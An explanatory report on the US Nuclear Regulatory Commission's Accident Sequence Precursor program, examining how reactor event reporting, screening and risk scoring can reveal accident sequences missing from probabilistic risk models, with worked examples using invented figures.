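# Accident sequence precursor programs as a check on what risk models leave out

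## Nuclear risk models and the problem of missing accident sequences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, runs the Accident Sequence Precursor program. Since 1979, the program's analysts have reviewed the mishaps that plants report, picked out those that could have formed part of a serious accident, and calculated how close each came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down or melt. An event counts as a precursor if it scores above a set threshold, today usually a one-in-a-million chance of core damage.

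For that calculation, analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, a model that lists the accident sequences for a plant and estimates how often each would occur. Events at plants also test the model, because occasionally one follows a sequence that isn't on the list. The program exists partly because of doubts about what the first large PRA had left out.

### From a small tree to a core damage frequency

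Engineers turned to PRA because there had been too few reactor accidents to estimate their frequency from the record. According to slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plant design and operation also keep changing, so the past record may not be a reliable guide to the next year. Analysts therefore break an accident into failures of components such as pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to provide statistics, and combine those failures using logic. An event tree starts from a disturbance (the initiating event) and follows what could happen next as systems work or fail, while a fault tree traces one failure back to its causes.

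Take a plant that loses its electricity supply from the grid. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that this happens once in 20 years, or 0.05 times per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The cooling pumps need power from somewhere, so two emergency diesel generators should start, and either one is enough. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and one time in ten they do not manage it. The event tree has three paths:

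| After the loss of grid power | Frequency per reactor-year | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.05 × 0.9981 = 0.0499 | Core safe |
| Both diesels fail, operators restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.9 = 0.0000855 | Core safe |
| Both diesels fail, operators do not restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.1 = 0.0000095 | Core damage |

The 0.0019 comes from a fault tree whose top event is "no power from the diesels". An "or" gate below it has two inputs: both generators fail separately, or one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops them together. The separate failures feed an "and" gate because both must occur, so their probabilities are multiplied, giving 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. If the contaminated fuel has a probability of 0.001, adding the two inputs gives 0.0019, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are this small. Engineers call the shared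 cause a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooked it would have calculated 0.0009, less than half the total.

A full PRA repeats this for every initiating event on its list and adds up the paths that end badly. The sum is the core damage frequency, or CDF:

CDF = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here each f is the yearly frequency of one initiating event, and each p is the probability that core damage follows from it by any of the listed paths. The sum has n terms because the analysts thought of n initiating events. A sequence that nobody listed contributes zero, however likely it is in the real plant, and error bands on the listed terms do not account for it. This is the problem of completeness, the degree to which a risk model contains the sequences that can occur. A model may omit a whole initiating event, a branch of an event tree, or a cause deep inside a fault tree, such as the fuel.

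### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first PRA of commercial reactors was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took sixty people and various consultants three years and cost about four million dollars. The team screened thousands of possible accident paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By then, American reactors of the kind they studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

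Rasmussen's team wrote that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every sequence that mattered, but that their systematic approach made it unlikely they had missed one large enough to change the overall risk significantly. They based this partly on the fact that a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, and engineers know the physical processes that can melt it. That argument has some force about how sequences end, but it gives much less assurance about how many ways a plant's pumps, cables and people can lead to melted fuel.

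In 1977, after a long controversy over the study, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included both past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the event tree and fault tree method sound and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty.

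They conceded that no tree can be complete in the mathematical sense. A real plant has perhaps billions of logical paths through it, so every method of analysis has to choose a manageable subset. The question is whether the omitted part is small, and they counted an omission as significant if it doubled the overall risk. They also noticed a problem separate from omission. The trees branch on yes or no, but real valves sometimes only leak, and real fires may be small or large, caught early or late.

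Lewis and colleagues then made an argument on which precursor analysis still rests. Several hundred reactor-years of operation without a melt allowed a true accident rate as high as, very roughly, one in a few hundred per reactor-year. The study's figure was one in 20,000, less than a hundred times lower. If sequences missing from the study filled that gap, the opening stages of such accidents, which must be more common than the accidents themselves, should already have begun to appear in the plants. The group knew of no recognized examples, except possibly a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences could raise the total by a small factor at most, and not by ten times or more. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could apply the method to so complex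 a machine with enough confidence to put the total probability of all sequences, known and unknown, well below the limit set by operating experience.

The reassuring half of this argument is weak because it depends on what had been "recognized", and nobody was looking systematically. The group therefore recommended that potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appeared, should receive "the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400", with peer review. This recommendation is in the chapter on completeness, a connection that is easy to miss in later accounts that summarize it as a call to make more use of operating data. Kevin Coyne of the NRC notes in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024) that one stated motive was uncertainty about whether the study's list of accident sequences was complete.

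### Three Mile Island and the start of the program

On 18 January 1979, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent Congress the Commission's policy statement on the Reactor Safety Study in light of the Lewis report, along with its instructions to the staff (Hendrie, 1979). On 28 March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater, the flow that carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened and stuck, as one had at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The NRC slides describe the accident as an "unlikely confluence of 'likely' events", the kind of combination a precursor search ought to be able to catch.

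Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the agency's Division of Risk Analysis set up the precursor program that summer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the program to both the Lewis report and the special inquiry into Three Mile Island, which called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. The inquiry did not report until January 1980, however, so it may have strengthened the case for the program but could not have started it.

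Martin Sattison, who worked on the program's models at the Idaho national laboratory, thinks the timing did some harm. After the accident, people urgently wanted to know how likely another one was, whether existing PRAs could have predicted it, and how close other plants had already come. In his view, these questions led the program to focus on scoring individual events rather than on broader aims, such as ranking kinds of precursor by how often they occur. The first models were also crude, with one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs. Each set covered four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of offsite power, a small leak of coolant and a break in a steam line. Analysts drew new trees for events of interest that fitted none of these.

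### Three ways in which events can test a model

The NRC deliberately left the program's objective vague at first so that its analysts could experiment, as Robert Minogue, then the agency's director of research, recalled four years into the work. His memorandum, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), listed three objectives: to identify the sequences most likely to have led to severe core damage, to search for elements of accidents that PRAs did not predict or predicted poorly, and to estimate frequencies for comparison with those in PRAs. Each objective checks a model in a different way, and a model can pass one check while failing another.

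One check is fit, meaning whether the event lies on any sequence in the model. In the small plant with two diesels, suppose that both generators start but a faulty switchboard keeps their current from reaching the pumps. Neither tree includes that sequence. A single such event is enough to show a gap, which makes fit the most direct check on completeness. Sattison wrote that if noteworthy events turn up that analysts cannot map, "the risk models may not be adequate." But a long series of events that all fit does not show that the models are complete, because the plants may not yet have started down an unlisted path, or nobody may have noticed when they did.

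A ranking check compares the sequences that actual events fall on with those the model ranks highest. A PRA may include a sequence but rate it as negligible. If real plants keep getting partway along that sequence, the numbers the PRA assigns to it are suspect.

The check of the total compares the accident frequency implied by all the events together with the frequency in the PRA. Over 1,000 reactor-years, plants like the small example should lose grid power about 50 times and have about 0.1 double diesel failures on those occasions. Three double failures in the records would discredit the estimated probability of 0.0019 long before any core melted. The failures alone would not show whether the tree omitted a cause or underestimated one it already included.

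Minogue thought the program was most reliable at identifying important sequences and least reliable at estimating the overall frequency of core damage. He reasoned that estimates farther along an event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. He had in mind an ongoing dispute over the program's first published total, in 1982, which was well above PRA predictions.

He judged that most precursors fit the models, calling them "totally rational scenarios" whose sequence analysts could have predicted, although nobody could reasonably expect a PRA to identify every way in which every component might fail. PRA could readily predict the loss of functions and systems at Three Mile Island, he wrote, but it did not model the operators' part well, in which people took a wrong action instead of merely omitting a right one. Whether an event fits a model therefore depends on how detailed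 the model is. A tree with a branch labeled "cooling fails" will accommodate almost any accident, including those whose causes never occurred to the analysts who drew it. An analyst who uses such coarse trees will find few missing sequences and can learn little from that result.

Using precursor programs to check risk models for completeness is also circular. Sattison lists, as one condition for a good program, risk assessment mature enough to give confidence that analysts have already identified the potential accident sequences. Scoring events does require a model of that quality, but a completeness check is most useful where that confidence is missing.

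### How the NRC has described the purpose since

The agency's later descriptions still include testing, but as a minor aim. Travers (2002), in *Status of Accident Sequence Precursor and SPAR Model Development Programs*, told the Commissioners that the primary objective was to identify, document and rank the events most likely to lead to severe core damage. Providing "a partial check" on the dominant accident scenarios in PRAs came last among the secondary objectives. In this report's terms, that is a check of ranking, because it concerns scenarios that PRAs already rank highest.

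By 2013 the phrase had become more ambitious and less specific. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists "a partial validation of the current state of practice in risk assessment" as one of three objectives. "Partial" is accurate in both versions. Precursors can test a model when the events that contribute to an accident occur separately and fairly often, as they did before Three Mile Island. They are much less useful for disasters such as the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima in Japan, where a single rare event causes most of the damage.

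The 2024 program description has no such phrase in its objectives. Under additional objectives, it lists feedback to improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models (the agency's own PRAs of particular plants) and insights into the adequacy of PRA standards and guidance. Its examples of feedback are common-cause failures, recovery actions by operators, support systems and alternative ways of keeping the core safe. Some of this feedback could add a missing path to a model, while some, such as crediting a recovery action, refines an existing path and often lowers its calculated risk. The emphasis has moved from judging the models to maintaining them, as one should probably expect once an agency depends on its models for daily decisions.

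Those models still have known gaps. Coyne counts 67 SPAR models, which together represent every operating American reactor. All of them cover internal failures, high winds and earthquakes, but only 23 include fire. In 1978 the Lewis group singled out one event as a possible precursor missing from the Reactor Safety Study, and fire was the hazard behind it.

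## How reactor events are reported and screened

In 2024, the companies that run American reactors sent the NRC 165 reports of events at their plants. Reviewers set 141 aside after a first reading, and the program's analysts examined the other 24. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year. One of them, a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, did not appear in any event report, and the analysts learned of it from an inspection.

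The program therefore tests risk models against a small and heavily filtered set of events. If the filters tend to remove unusual events, a run of precursors that all fit the models is weaker evidence for those models than it seems.

### What plants must report

Section 50.73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's operator to send the NRC a licensee event report (LER) within 60 days of discovering an event of a listed kind. Most of the listed kinds concern known safety functions. For example, operators report that the reactor shut down automatically, that a fault could have prevented a safety system from working, or that the plant ran in a condition prohibited by its technical specifications (the operating limits in its license). Operators must also report any "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degraded safety, which is a more open category. An event outside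 the risk model could well qualify as an unanalyzed condition, provided someone at the plant recognizes it as one.

Safety systems usually have two or more trains, which are duplicate sets of equipment, and one train can often do the job alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that operators do not typically file a licensee event report (LER) when only one train fails. They do file one if the failure also breaks an operating limit, as Catawba in South Carolina did in 2024 over a faulty ventilation control in a diesel generator room. No LER followed when a generator at Waterford failed a 24-hour test on 7 October 2024, although the NRC counts it as out of action for 94 days.

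The agency heard of it because operators' reports are not its only source. It stations resident inspectors at the plants, where they can follow failed tests and repairs from day to day, and sends other inspectors to visit. Their reports reveal some of what operators leave out.

The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) narrowed the rules to spare operators the burden of reporting events "of little or no safety significance". Reviewers for the precursor program's first study had read about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, or some 1,760 a year. Plants now send less than a tenth as many a year, although more reactors are running. Better operation and narrower rules probably each account for part of the fall. Leaving out minor events does little harm to the scoring of accidents people already understand. It does more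 harm to the search for accident sequences missing from risk models, because regulators judge which events are minor by what they already believe about risk.

More cuts may follow. A separate rule requires operators to notify the agency promptly of certain events, and in 2022 the NRC recommended dropping six of its nonemergency categories. Dropping them would have little effect on the precursor program, since its reviewers work from the later written reports. Cuts to inspections would affect the program more, because with fewer inspections the Waterford diesel might never have been counted. The NRC has acknowledged that the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 left some of that year's reactor inspections undone, and its staff have since recommended revising the routine inspection program. In September 2026, the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules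 (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). A letter published that month by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many changes on safety and independent oversight.

### The first reading in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory, under contract to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reads the licensee event reports (LERs) from power reactors, except those about security. Its staff look for possible precursors while collecting statistics on initiating events and system failures from the same reports. They pass an event on if it meets at least one of five criteria, which the NRC dates to 1988 and has since changed.

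| Criterion | Events it admits |
|---|---|
| Complicated shutdown | An unplanned scram (rapid shutdown) with a further problem, such as control rods that fail to insert, a safety-related electrical bus that loses power, or a need for emergency procedures beyond the ordinary shutdown one |
| Core damage initiator | A scram involving one of eight disturbances: loss of offsite power, of a safety-related bus, of instrument air, of safety-related cooling water or of the condenser; a ruptured steam generator tube; a loss-of-coolant accident; a break in a high-energy pipe |
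| Failed safety equipment | Loss of function in at least one train of seven listed groups of equipment, including emergency power, emergency cooling, auxiliary feedwater and relief valves |
| Operator's own estimate | An event that the operator scores at one in a million or more |
| Reviewer's judgment | Any other event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage |

The program drops about 85 percent of reports at this point because they meet none of these criteria. The eight disturbances come from a study of what went wrong at American plants between 1987 and 1995.

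### The analyst's review

NRC analysts review the remaining reports. They can often dismiss an event by making the pessimistic assumption that the equipment failed completely, for as long as it plausibly could have, and showing that the score still falls below the threshold. They can also dismiss an event without a calculation, for example if the equipment could still have done its job or the outage was shorter than the technical specifications allow. If they cannot readily calculate the risk, they may also use other evidence that it was minimal.

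A fire at Waterford in March 2024 was not counted as a precursor, although it involved several failures. A main transformer failed and burned, and half of the plant's safety equipment lost grid power and switched to its diesel generator. The feedwater controls then malfunctioned and overcooled the reactor, which triggered a signal for emergency cooling. The analyst put the chance of core damage at about six in a million. The threshold for an initiating event is either one in a million or the plant's own chance of core damage after an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of the condenser, whichever is higher. At Waterford that chance is 18 in a million, so the fire fell below the threshold.

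A much smaller event at the Hatch plant in Georgia is more relevant to missing sequences. In December 2023, a failed circuit card in one cooling system produced electronic noise that closed a steam valve in another, so that system could no longer start automatically. Both systems can pump water into the reactor at high pressure, so each is a backup for the other. The analyst noted that the system with the bad card stayed operable and that the plant restored the other within about four hours, when the limit was 14 days. The outage was too short to justify a calculation.

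If the plant's risk model had no path by which a card in one system could disable its backup, a four-hour outage shows that gap as well as a four-month one would. Screening out the event is reasonable as a judgment of risk, but analysts who sort events by their modeled risk will discard some of the best evidence about the model because the plant noticed the problem quickly.

### Inspection findings in place of a separate analysis

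When inspectors conclude that a plant fell short of a standard it should have met, the NRC calls this a performance deficiency and grades the finding by how much it raised the probability of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, White from there to one in 100,000, Yellow from there to one in 10,000, and Red anything higher. Since 2006 the precursor program has used these grades where it can instead of repeating the analysis. Any finding above Green counts as a precursor if it concerns core damage, and its color serves as its official score.

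Eight of the ten precursors for 2024 came from inspection findings, and the other two came from separate analyses. The grade for one of those findings, at Waterford, is still preliminary. Inspection findings accounted for 51 percent of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, down from 69 percent in the ten years to 2016.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts do their own calculation if the event included an initiating event, if it overlapped with another degraded condition, or if inspectors found no deficiency to grade. The agency does not apply this rule strictly. Its table for 2024 gives a White finding as the result for an automatic shutdown at South Texas, even though an automatic shutdown is an initiating event.

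The exception for blameless failures matters a good deal, as a 2023 diesel generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows. The NRC issued a preliminary finding above Green but later decided that no performance deficiency had occurred. It found a minor violation in the maintenance instructions but could not directly attribute the failure to it. Because no final grade followed, the precursor analysts calculated their own values, which were one in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other. Both were precursors, and a program that relied only on findings would have missed them.

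Inspection may miss events that the risk models leave out, because a failure that nobody foresaw is quite likely to be nobody's fault. Inspectors also start from standards, which people write for problems they know about. The agency grades inspection findings with the same SPAR models that the precursor program uses, so an event missing from the models may score too low in both processes to get attention. In the Waterford case, inspection made up for a missing report about an ordinary piece of equipment but did not reveal anything missing from the models.

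### Overlapping outages

Some of the most dangerous conditions involve two unremarkable problems at once. The NRC calls it a windowed event when two or more pieces of equipment are out of action at the same time for separate reasons. In one of the agency's examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since its last successful test. During that month, the plant had taken its other diesel out of service for five days of planned maintenance, so without anyone knowing it, the plant had no working diesel for those five days.

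In the previous section's invented example of a small plant, the chance of losing grid power and failing to restore it in time is about seven in 100,000 over the five days without either diesel. The remaining 25 days, with one diesel not working and the other available, come to about one in 100,000.

An overlap discovered after an event can also change how serious the event appears. In another of the agency's examples, a reactor shuts down smoothly without needing one of its backup cooling pumps. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and it turns out that the pump could not have run on the day of the shutdown either.

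Inspectors' grades generally miss such combinations because each grade covers a single deficiency. Precursor analysts look for them in the plant's other LERs, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists several limits on that search. Analysts go back one year at most, and usually only as far as the outage under review. They may also finish before the plant files the report that would have revealed the overlap. They do not reopen completed analyses, but they do check for overlaps if the later report itself passes the screen. The largest gap is probably the single-train failures that never produce an LER, which analysts try to find by reading inspection reports and talking to the agency's regional risk specialists.

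These missed overlaps weaken the program both as a record of close calls and as a test of risk models. If outages coincided more often than a PRA predicts for independent failures, that would suggest the model omits a common cause, like the contaminated fuel in the earlier example. Analysts cannot detect this excess if one of the two overlapping outages tends to go unrecorded.

### Can the screen find what the models lack?

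Four of the five criteria depend on existing knowledge of accidents. The lists of complications, disturbances and safety equipment cover things that PRAs already contain. The operator's estimate comes from a PRA and has the same gaps. Identifying an event outside the model therefore depends mainly on the reviewer's judgment or on an inspector. Even the reviewer must work out from a written report how the event could have led to core damage through a sequence that the modelers missed.

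The bias is milder than this suggests, because the criteria mostly describe effects, whatever their cause. At Hatch in 1985, water from a ventilation duct fell onto an instrument panel in the control room. A relief valve stuck open and a high-pressure cooling system failed. Few analysts would have included that cause in a fault tree, but today's reviewers would admit the event at once because both the valve and the cooling system are on their list. The Hatch circuit card passed the first screen for the same reason. The lists help much less when the unfamiliar part is the initiating event itself or a structure that everyone assumed would hold.

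One rough test of the current screening criteria is to apply them to the program's own worst cases. Between 1985 and 2002, the program recorded eight significant precursors, events with a core damage probability of at least one in a thousand. Six involve a disturbance or piece of safety equipment listed in the criteria. A seventh, at Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1994, involves neither. The reactor was already shut down when operators carried out two incompatible operations at once and sent 9,200 gallons of its coolant into a storage tank. The criteria for disturbances and complications both begin with a scram, and the crew stopped the loss before any listed system failed. The event had a core damage probability of three in a thousand, but whether it passed the current screen would probably depend on a reviewer's judgment.

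The last of the eight events is Davis-Besse in 2002, where the head of the reactor vessel had degraded. The vessel is not on the equipment list, but problems with the plant's emergency cooling, found on other dates, would have qualified. All eight events reached the analysts, so reviewers can evidently spot trouble that does not match a list. But the test can only use events that somebody caught, so it overstates how well the screen works.

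The recent record looks like what a screen built around familiar equipment would produce. Of the first seven rejected reports that the NRC lists for 2024, six had entered the screen as failures of safety equipment and one as a complicated shutdown. Six of the year's ten precursors were diesel generator problems. The other four involved a high-pressure cooling system, a relief valve, an automatic shutdown and a loss of offsite power. In its review of the decade, the agency observed that "no new component failure modes or mechanisms have been identified". That may be because the models are now nearly complete, but such a screen would tend to produce the same result even if they were incomplete.

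Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 serious events fall outside the risk models, and that reviewers forward 90 percent of the modeled events to analysts but only 30 percent of the unmodeled ones. Analysts would then receive about 86 modeled events and one or two unmodeled ones, and would estimate the unmodeled share at below 2 percent instead of 5. Nobody knows the true forwarding rates, so the share of precursors that fit the models does not show how complete the models are.

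Defenders of the program can point out that its first study, covering 1969 to 1979, also admitted any event outside the plant's design basis, the conditions and accidents that designers had to show it could withstand. Engineers defined the design basis for licensing, not for a PRA, so an event missing from the PRA could still qualify. This strengthens Minogue's judgment, based on the program's early years, that most precursors fitted the models. It is weaker support for that judgment today. The design basis and the early PRAs had much in common, since designers and modelers worried about many of the same pipe breaks and power failures, and the current criteria contain no such clause. A plant may still have to report an unanalyzed condition, but the reviewer in Idaho must rely on experience alone to decide whether to keep it.

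Studying the rejected reports would give a better answer than either side can get from the precursors. There are 141 a year, few enough for a second group of reviewers to read them all. They would ignore the risk scores and check only whether the plant's model could represent each event.

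## How an event is placed on the model and scored

An event that remains after the analyst's review gets a detailed analysis, unless an inspection grade can be used instead. The analyst changes the plant's SPAR model to match the plant's condition during the event and recalculates the chance of core damage. The result estimates how much protection remained after the observed failures.

When analysts are looking for missing sequences, the changes they make to the model matter more than the final score. If an analyst has to add something to the model before the event will fit, the model had a gap, and that gap may not be visible in the score.

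### Two kinds of score

Some events begin with a disturbance that calls on the safety systems, such as a loss of grid power or an automatic shutdown. For these, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP:

CCDP = P(core damage | initiating event, observed failures)

The vertical bar means "given". Because the disturbance has already happened, the analyst sets its probability to 1 instead of using its yearly frequency, then adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead from it to core damage.

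In other events, safety equipment was out of order for a while but nothing called on it. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability, or ΔCDP, over the time T (in years) that the condition lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (CDF with the condition − normal CDF) × T

The subtraction removes the risk that would have existed anyway. An appendix to the NRC's *Events Applicable to Zion Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2* (1996) gives the example of a hypothetical plant with one of its four safety systems out of service for 360 hours. The chance of core damage in that time is 46.7 in a million, but it would have been 29.4 in a million with all four systems working, so the outage added 17.3 in a million. Reports on events before 1994 also called this difference a CCDP, so the term may refer to different quantities in old and new tables.

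If a reactor shuts down while some of its safety equipment is already broken, the analyst calculates both scores and keeps the higher.

The one-in-a-million threshold (10⁻⁶) applies to both scores. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls precursors "important" from 10⁻⁴ and "significant" from 10⁻³, and it reports the significant ones to Congress. Initiating events can face a higher, plant-specific threshold, which excluded the Waterford fire. Since 1988, this threshold has kept routine shutdowns, in which all the safety equipment works, off the list. It is higher for reactors that cope badly with a loss of feedwater, so a shutdown that counts as a precursor at one plant may have been less dangerous than one that doesn't count at another.

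### Matching the event to the model

The analyst first works out what happened, in what order, and what state the plant was in. The duration of a fault is often uncertain, because a test that finds a failed pump does not show when it failed. For events in 1982 and 1983, analysts assumed the fault had lasted half the interval between tests unless they had better information.

Next comes the comparison with the model. The 1996 NRC appendix describes what analysts did in each case:

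| What the comparison finds | What the analyst does | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The failed component is in the model | Sets its failure probability to 1 | None |
| The component is missing, but the equipment it disables is there | Marks that equipment as failed | A missing cause |
| No change of probabilities can represent the event | Adds a failure to the system model or draws another event tree | A missing failure or path |
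| The event cannot reasonably be modeled | Describes it and gives no score | Possible, but unclear |

The appendix gives a circuit breaker that supplies several pumps as an example of a cause missing from the model. If the model includes the pumps but not the breaker, the analyst marks all the pumps as failed. This is quick and gives a sensible score, but the gap is easy to overlook because the event seems to fit the model. Unless somebody adds the breaker, it still contributes nothing to the plant's calculated core damage frequency. Analysts of the 1982 and 1983 events probably used this shortcut often, since their models only partly covered supporting systems such as electrical supplies.

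After a first calculation, analysts now follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instructions to check the event trees and fault trees for "inconsistencies, errors, and incompleteness in the risk model". If they find any, they change the model and run it again. Each detailed analysis therefore checks the model's completeness, but only in the part that the event involves.

### Why successes keep their failure probabilities

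Suppose a plant loses grid power, one diesel generator fails to start, and the other runs until the grid returns. With full hindsight, the chance of core damage was zero, because the second generator worked. The same reasoning would give zero for every event that did not end in core damage.

Analysts treat observed failures and observed successes differently. If one generator failed and another worked, they set the failed generator's failure probability to 1 and leave the working one's at its normal value, as though it might still have failed. Equipment that wasn't needed during the event also keeps its normal value. The score then measures how likely the rest was to go wrong, given what had already gone wrong.

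This convention works well for ranking events. However, it keeps the failures that occurred while still assigning a chance of failure to equipment that worked, which is one reason adding up the scores overestimates the accident frequency.

### One failed generator and its twin

The small plant from the first section can serve again, with the same failure probabilities but a steadier grid that fails 0.03 times a year. In the normal state:

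CCDP = (0.03 × 0.03 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴

Normal CDF = 0.03 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Now a test finds one generator dead, and engineers establish that it had been dead for 30 days. The other generator's ordinary failure probability is 0.031, counting both its separate failures and the shared cause. But the dead generator is also evidence about its twin, because whatever stopped one may have stopped the other. A given generator fails with probability 0.031, and both fail together with probability 0.0019. So when one has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 0.0019 / 0.031, or about 0.061. A loss of grid power during those 30 days would have led to core damage with this probability:

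CCDP = 0.061 × 0.1 ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻³

ΔCDP ≈ (0.03 × 6.1 × 10⁻³ − 5.7 × 10⁻⁶) × 30/365 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

If the plant had instead taken the generator out of service for planned maintenance, nothing would have failed and there would be no reason to suspect the other generator. Its failure probability would stay at 0.031, and the score would fall by half. At the other extreme, engineers might find contaminated fuel in both tanks.

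| State of the first generator for 30 days | Chance that the other fails | CCDP if grid power is lost | ΔCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out for planned maintenance | 0.031 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failed, cause unknown | 0.061 | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failed, bad fuel in both tanks | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

About half of the failed generator's score therefore comes from the chance that its twin would fail from the same cause, and that half depends on the 0.001. If the shared cause were twice as likely, the score would rise from 15 to about 22 in a million.

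Analysts get such figures from the pooled records of many plants, since no single plant has enough double failures to count. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes one of the most widely adopted methods, the alpha factor model, which estimates shared failures from the ratio of shared to independent failures in past data. The ratio is usually an average over all causes. The model would therefore give the same chance of a shared failure whether a generator had bad fuel or a badly fitted part, although bad fuel is clearly more likely to affect an identical generator too. O'Connor and Mosleh want the model to account for the cause.

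The averaging helps with completeness because it lets an analyst allow for a shared cause without naming it. The common-cause term therefore covers some causes that nobody has thought of, which few other parts of a PRA do. But analysts normally apply the term to groups of similar components, such as two diesels or three pumps, so it can miss an unforeseen cause that disables a diesel and a pump together.

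### Avoiding double counting

Planned maintenance causes another difficulty because the models already account for it. A SPAR model includes a 0.0148 probability that a diesel is out for testing or maintenance at any moment, so an analyst who also enters an actual outage could count the same risk twice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its analysts compare the actual outage with the expected one. In its first example, one diesel has failed for three months, and the other is out for 15 hours of maintenance during that time. The model already includes about 32 hours of such outage, so the analyst doesn't change the model for it. In the second example, one diesel has failed for 15 days, and the other is out for seven of them. The model includes only about five hours of outage in 15 days. (The agency calculates two and a half hours because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but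 the conclusion is the same.) Because the actual outage is longer, the analyst scores the eight days with one diesel out and the seven days with both out separately, then adds the results. If the event includes an initiating event, the analyst always enters the actual outage, since the plant's state at that time is known.

### Recovery and hazards outside the model

The first estimate gives the crew no credit for undoing the failures. The analyst then asks whether the crew could have restored cooling by another route or repaired the equipment in time. For the 1982 and 1983 events, analysts used four standard probabilities that the crew would fail to do so:

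| Prospects for short-term recovery | Chance of not recovering |
|---|---|
| Not recoverable in time | 1.00 |
| Recoverable at the equipment itself | 0.55 |
| Recoverable from the control room, but with difficulty | 0.10 |
| Recoverable from the control room as a matter of routine | 0.01 |

Analysts made this choice by engineering judgment, and lowering a failure's non-recovery probability from 0.55 to 0.10 cuts the probability of the accident paths through it by more than a factor of five. Forester, Minarick and colleagues completed those analyses for *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1997) and acknowledged "genuine differences in opinion" among analysts and plant staff about how likely a crew was to recover from particular failures.

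Today a plant that wants credit for a backup must document that the equipment and procedure existed at the time of the event, that the operators had trained on them, and that they had enough time to use them. The plant must also consider whether using the backup would have taken people away from other repairs. It gets no credit for an improvised rescue, even one that looks obvious afterwards. This is sensible, but the score may therefore understate what a resourceful crew could do.

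Analysts use rougher methods for hazards that a model leaves out. They have included earthquakes in every score for a degraded condition since 2018, and high winds since 2020. The same diesel failure could therefore score higher in 2021 than in 2015 even if nothing at the plant had changed. For internal fires and floods, which most SPAR models still lack, the analyst consults the plant's own fire studies, some of them from the 1990s, and judges whether fire would raise the event's score above the threshold. If a backup pump has failed, for example, the analyst looks for fires that would disable the other pumps able to do its job.

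The program's handling of fire is one of the few cases where it deals openly with something its models lack. This works because the omission is well known and other studies can supply the missing analysis.

### Sensitivity tests and review

Analysts then rerun the calculation with different values for the assumptions they trust least, such as the duration or the common-cause figure. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook that the precursor analysts share with the inspectors' risk specialists, gives guidance on duration, common-cause failure and recovery.

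A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation, including those that end below the threshold. Division managers also review the evaluations of events that qualify as precursors. Since 2024 the plant has had 30 days to comment on any precursor. Before then, it saw a draft only if the score was 10⁻⁴ or more. The agency asks the plant whether the account of the event is accurate, whether the assumptions are sound, and whether the accident sequences agree with the plant's own analysis, if it has done one.

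The answer to the last of these questions could reveal a missing path, because the plant's engineers know its wiring and pipework better than the analysts in Washington do. But the plant gains from pointing out a backup that the analyst overlooked, and has little to gain from pointing out another way the core could melt.

Review can change the results. The NRC draft for 1982 and 1983 listed 115 precursors and 43 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze. The final version, by Forester and colleagues, listed 109 precursors and 46 such events.

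### Silt at Zion

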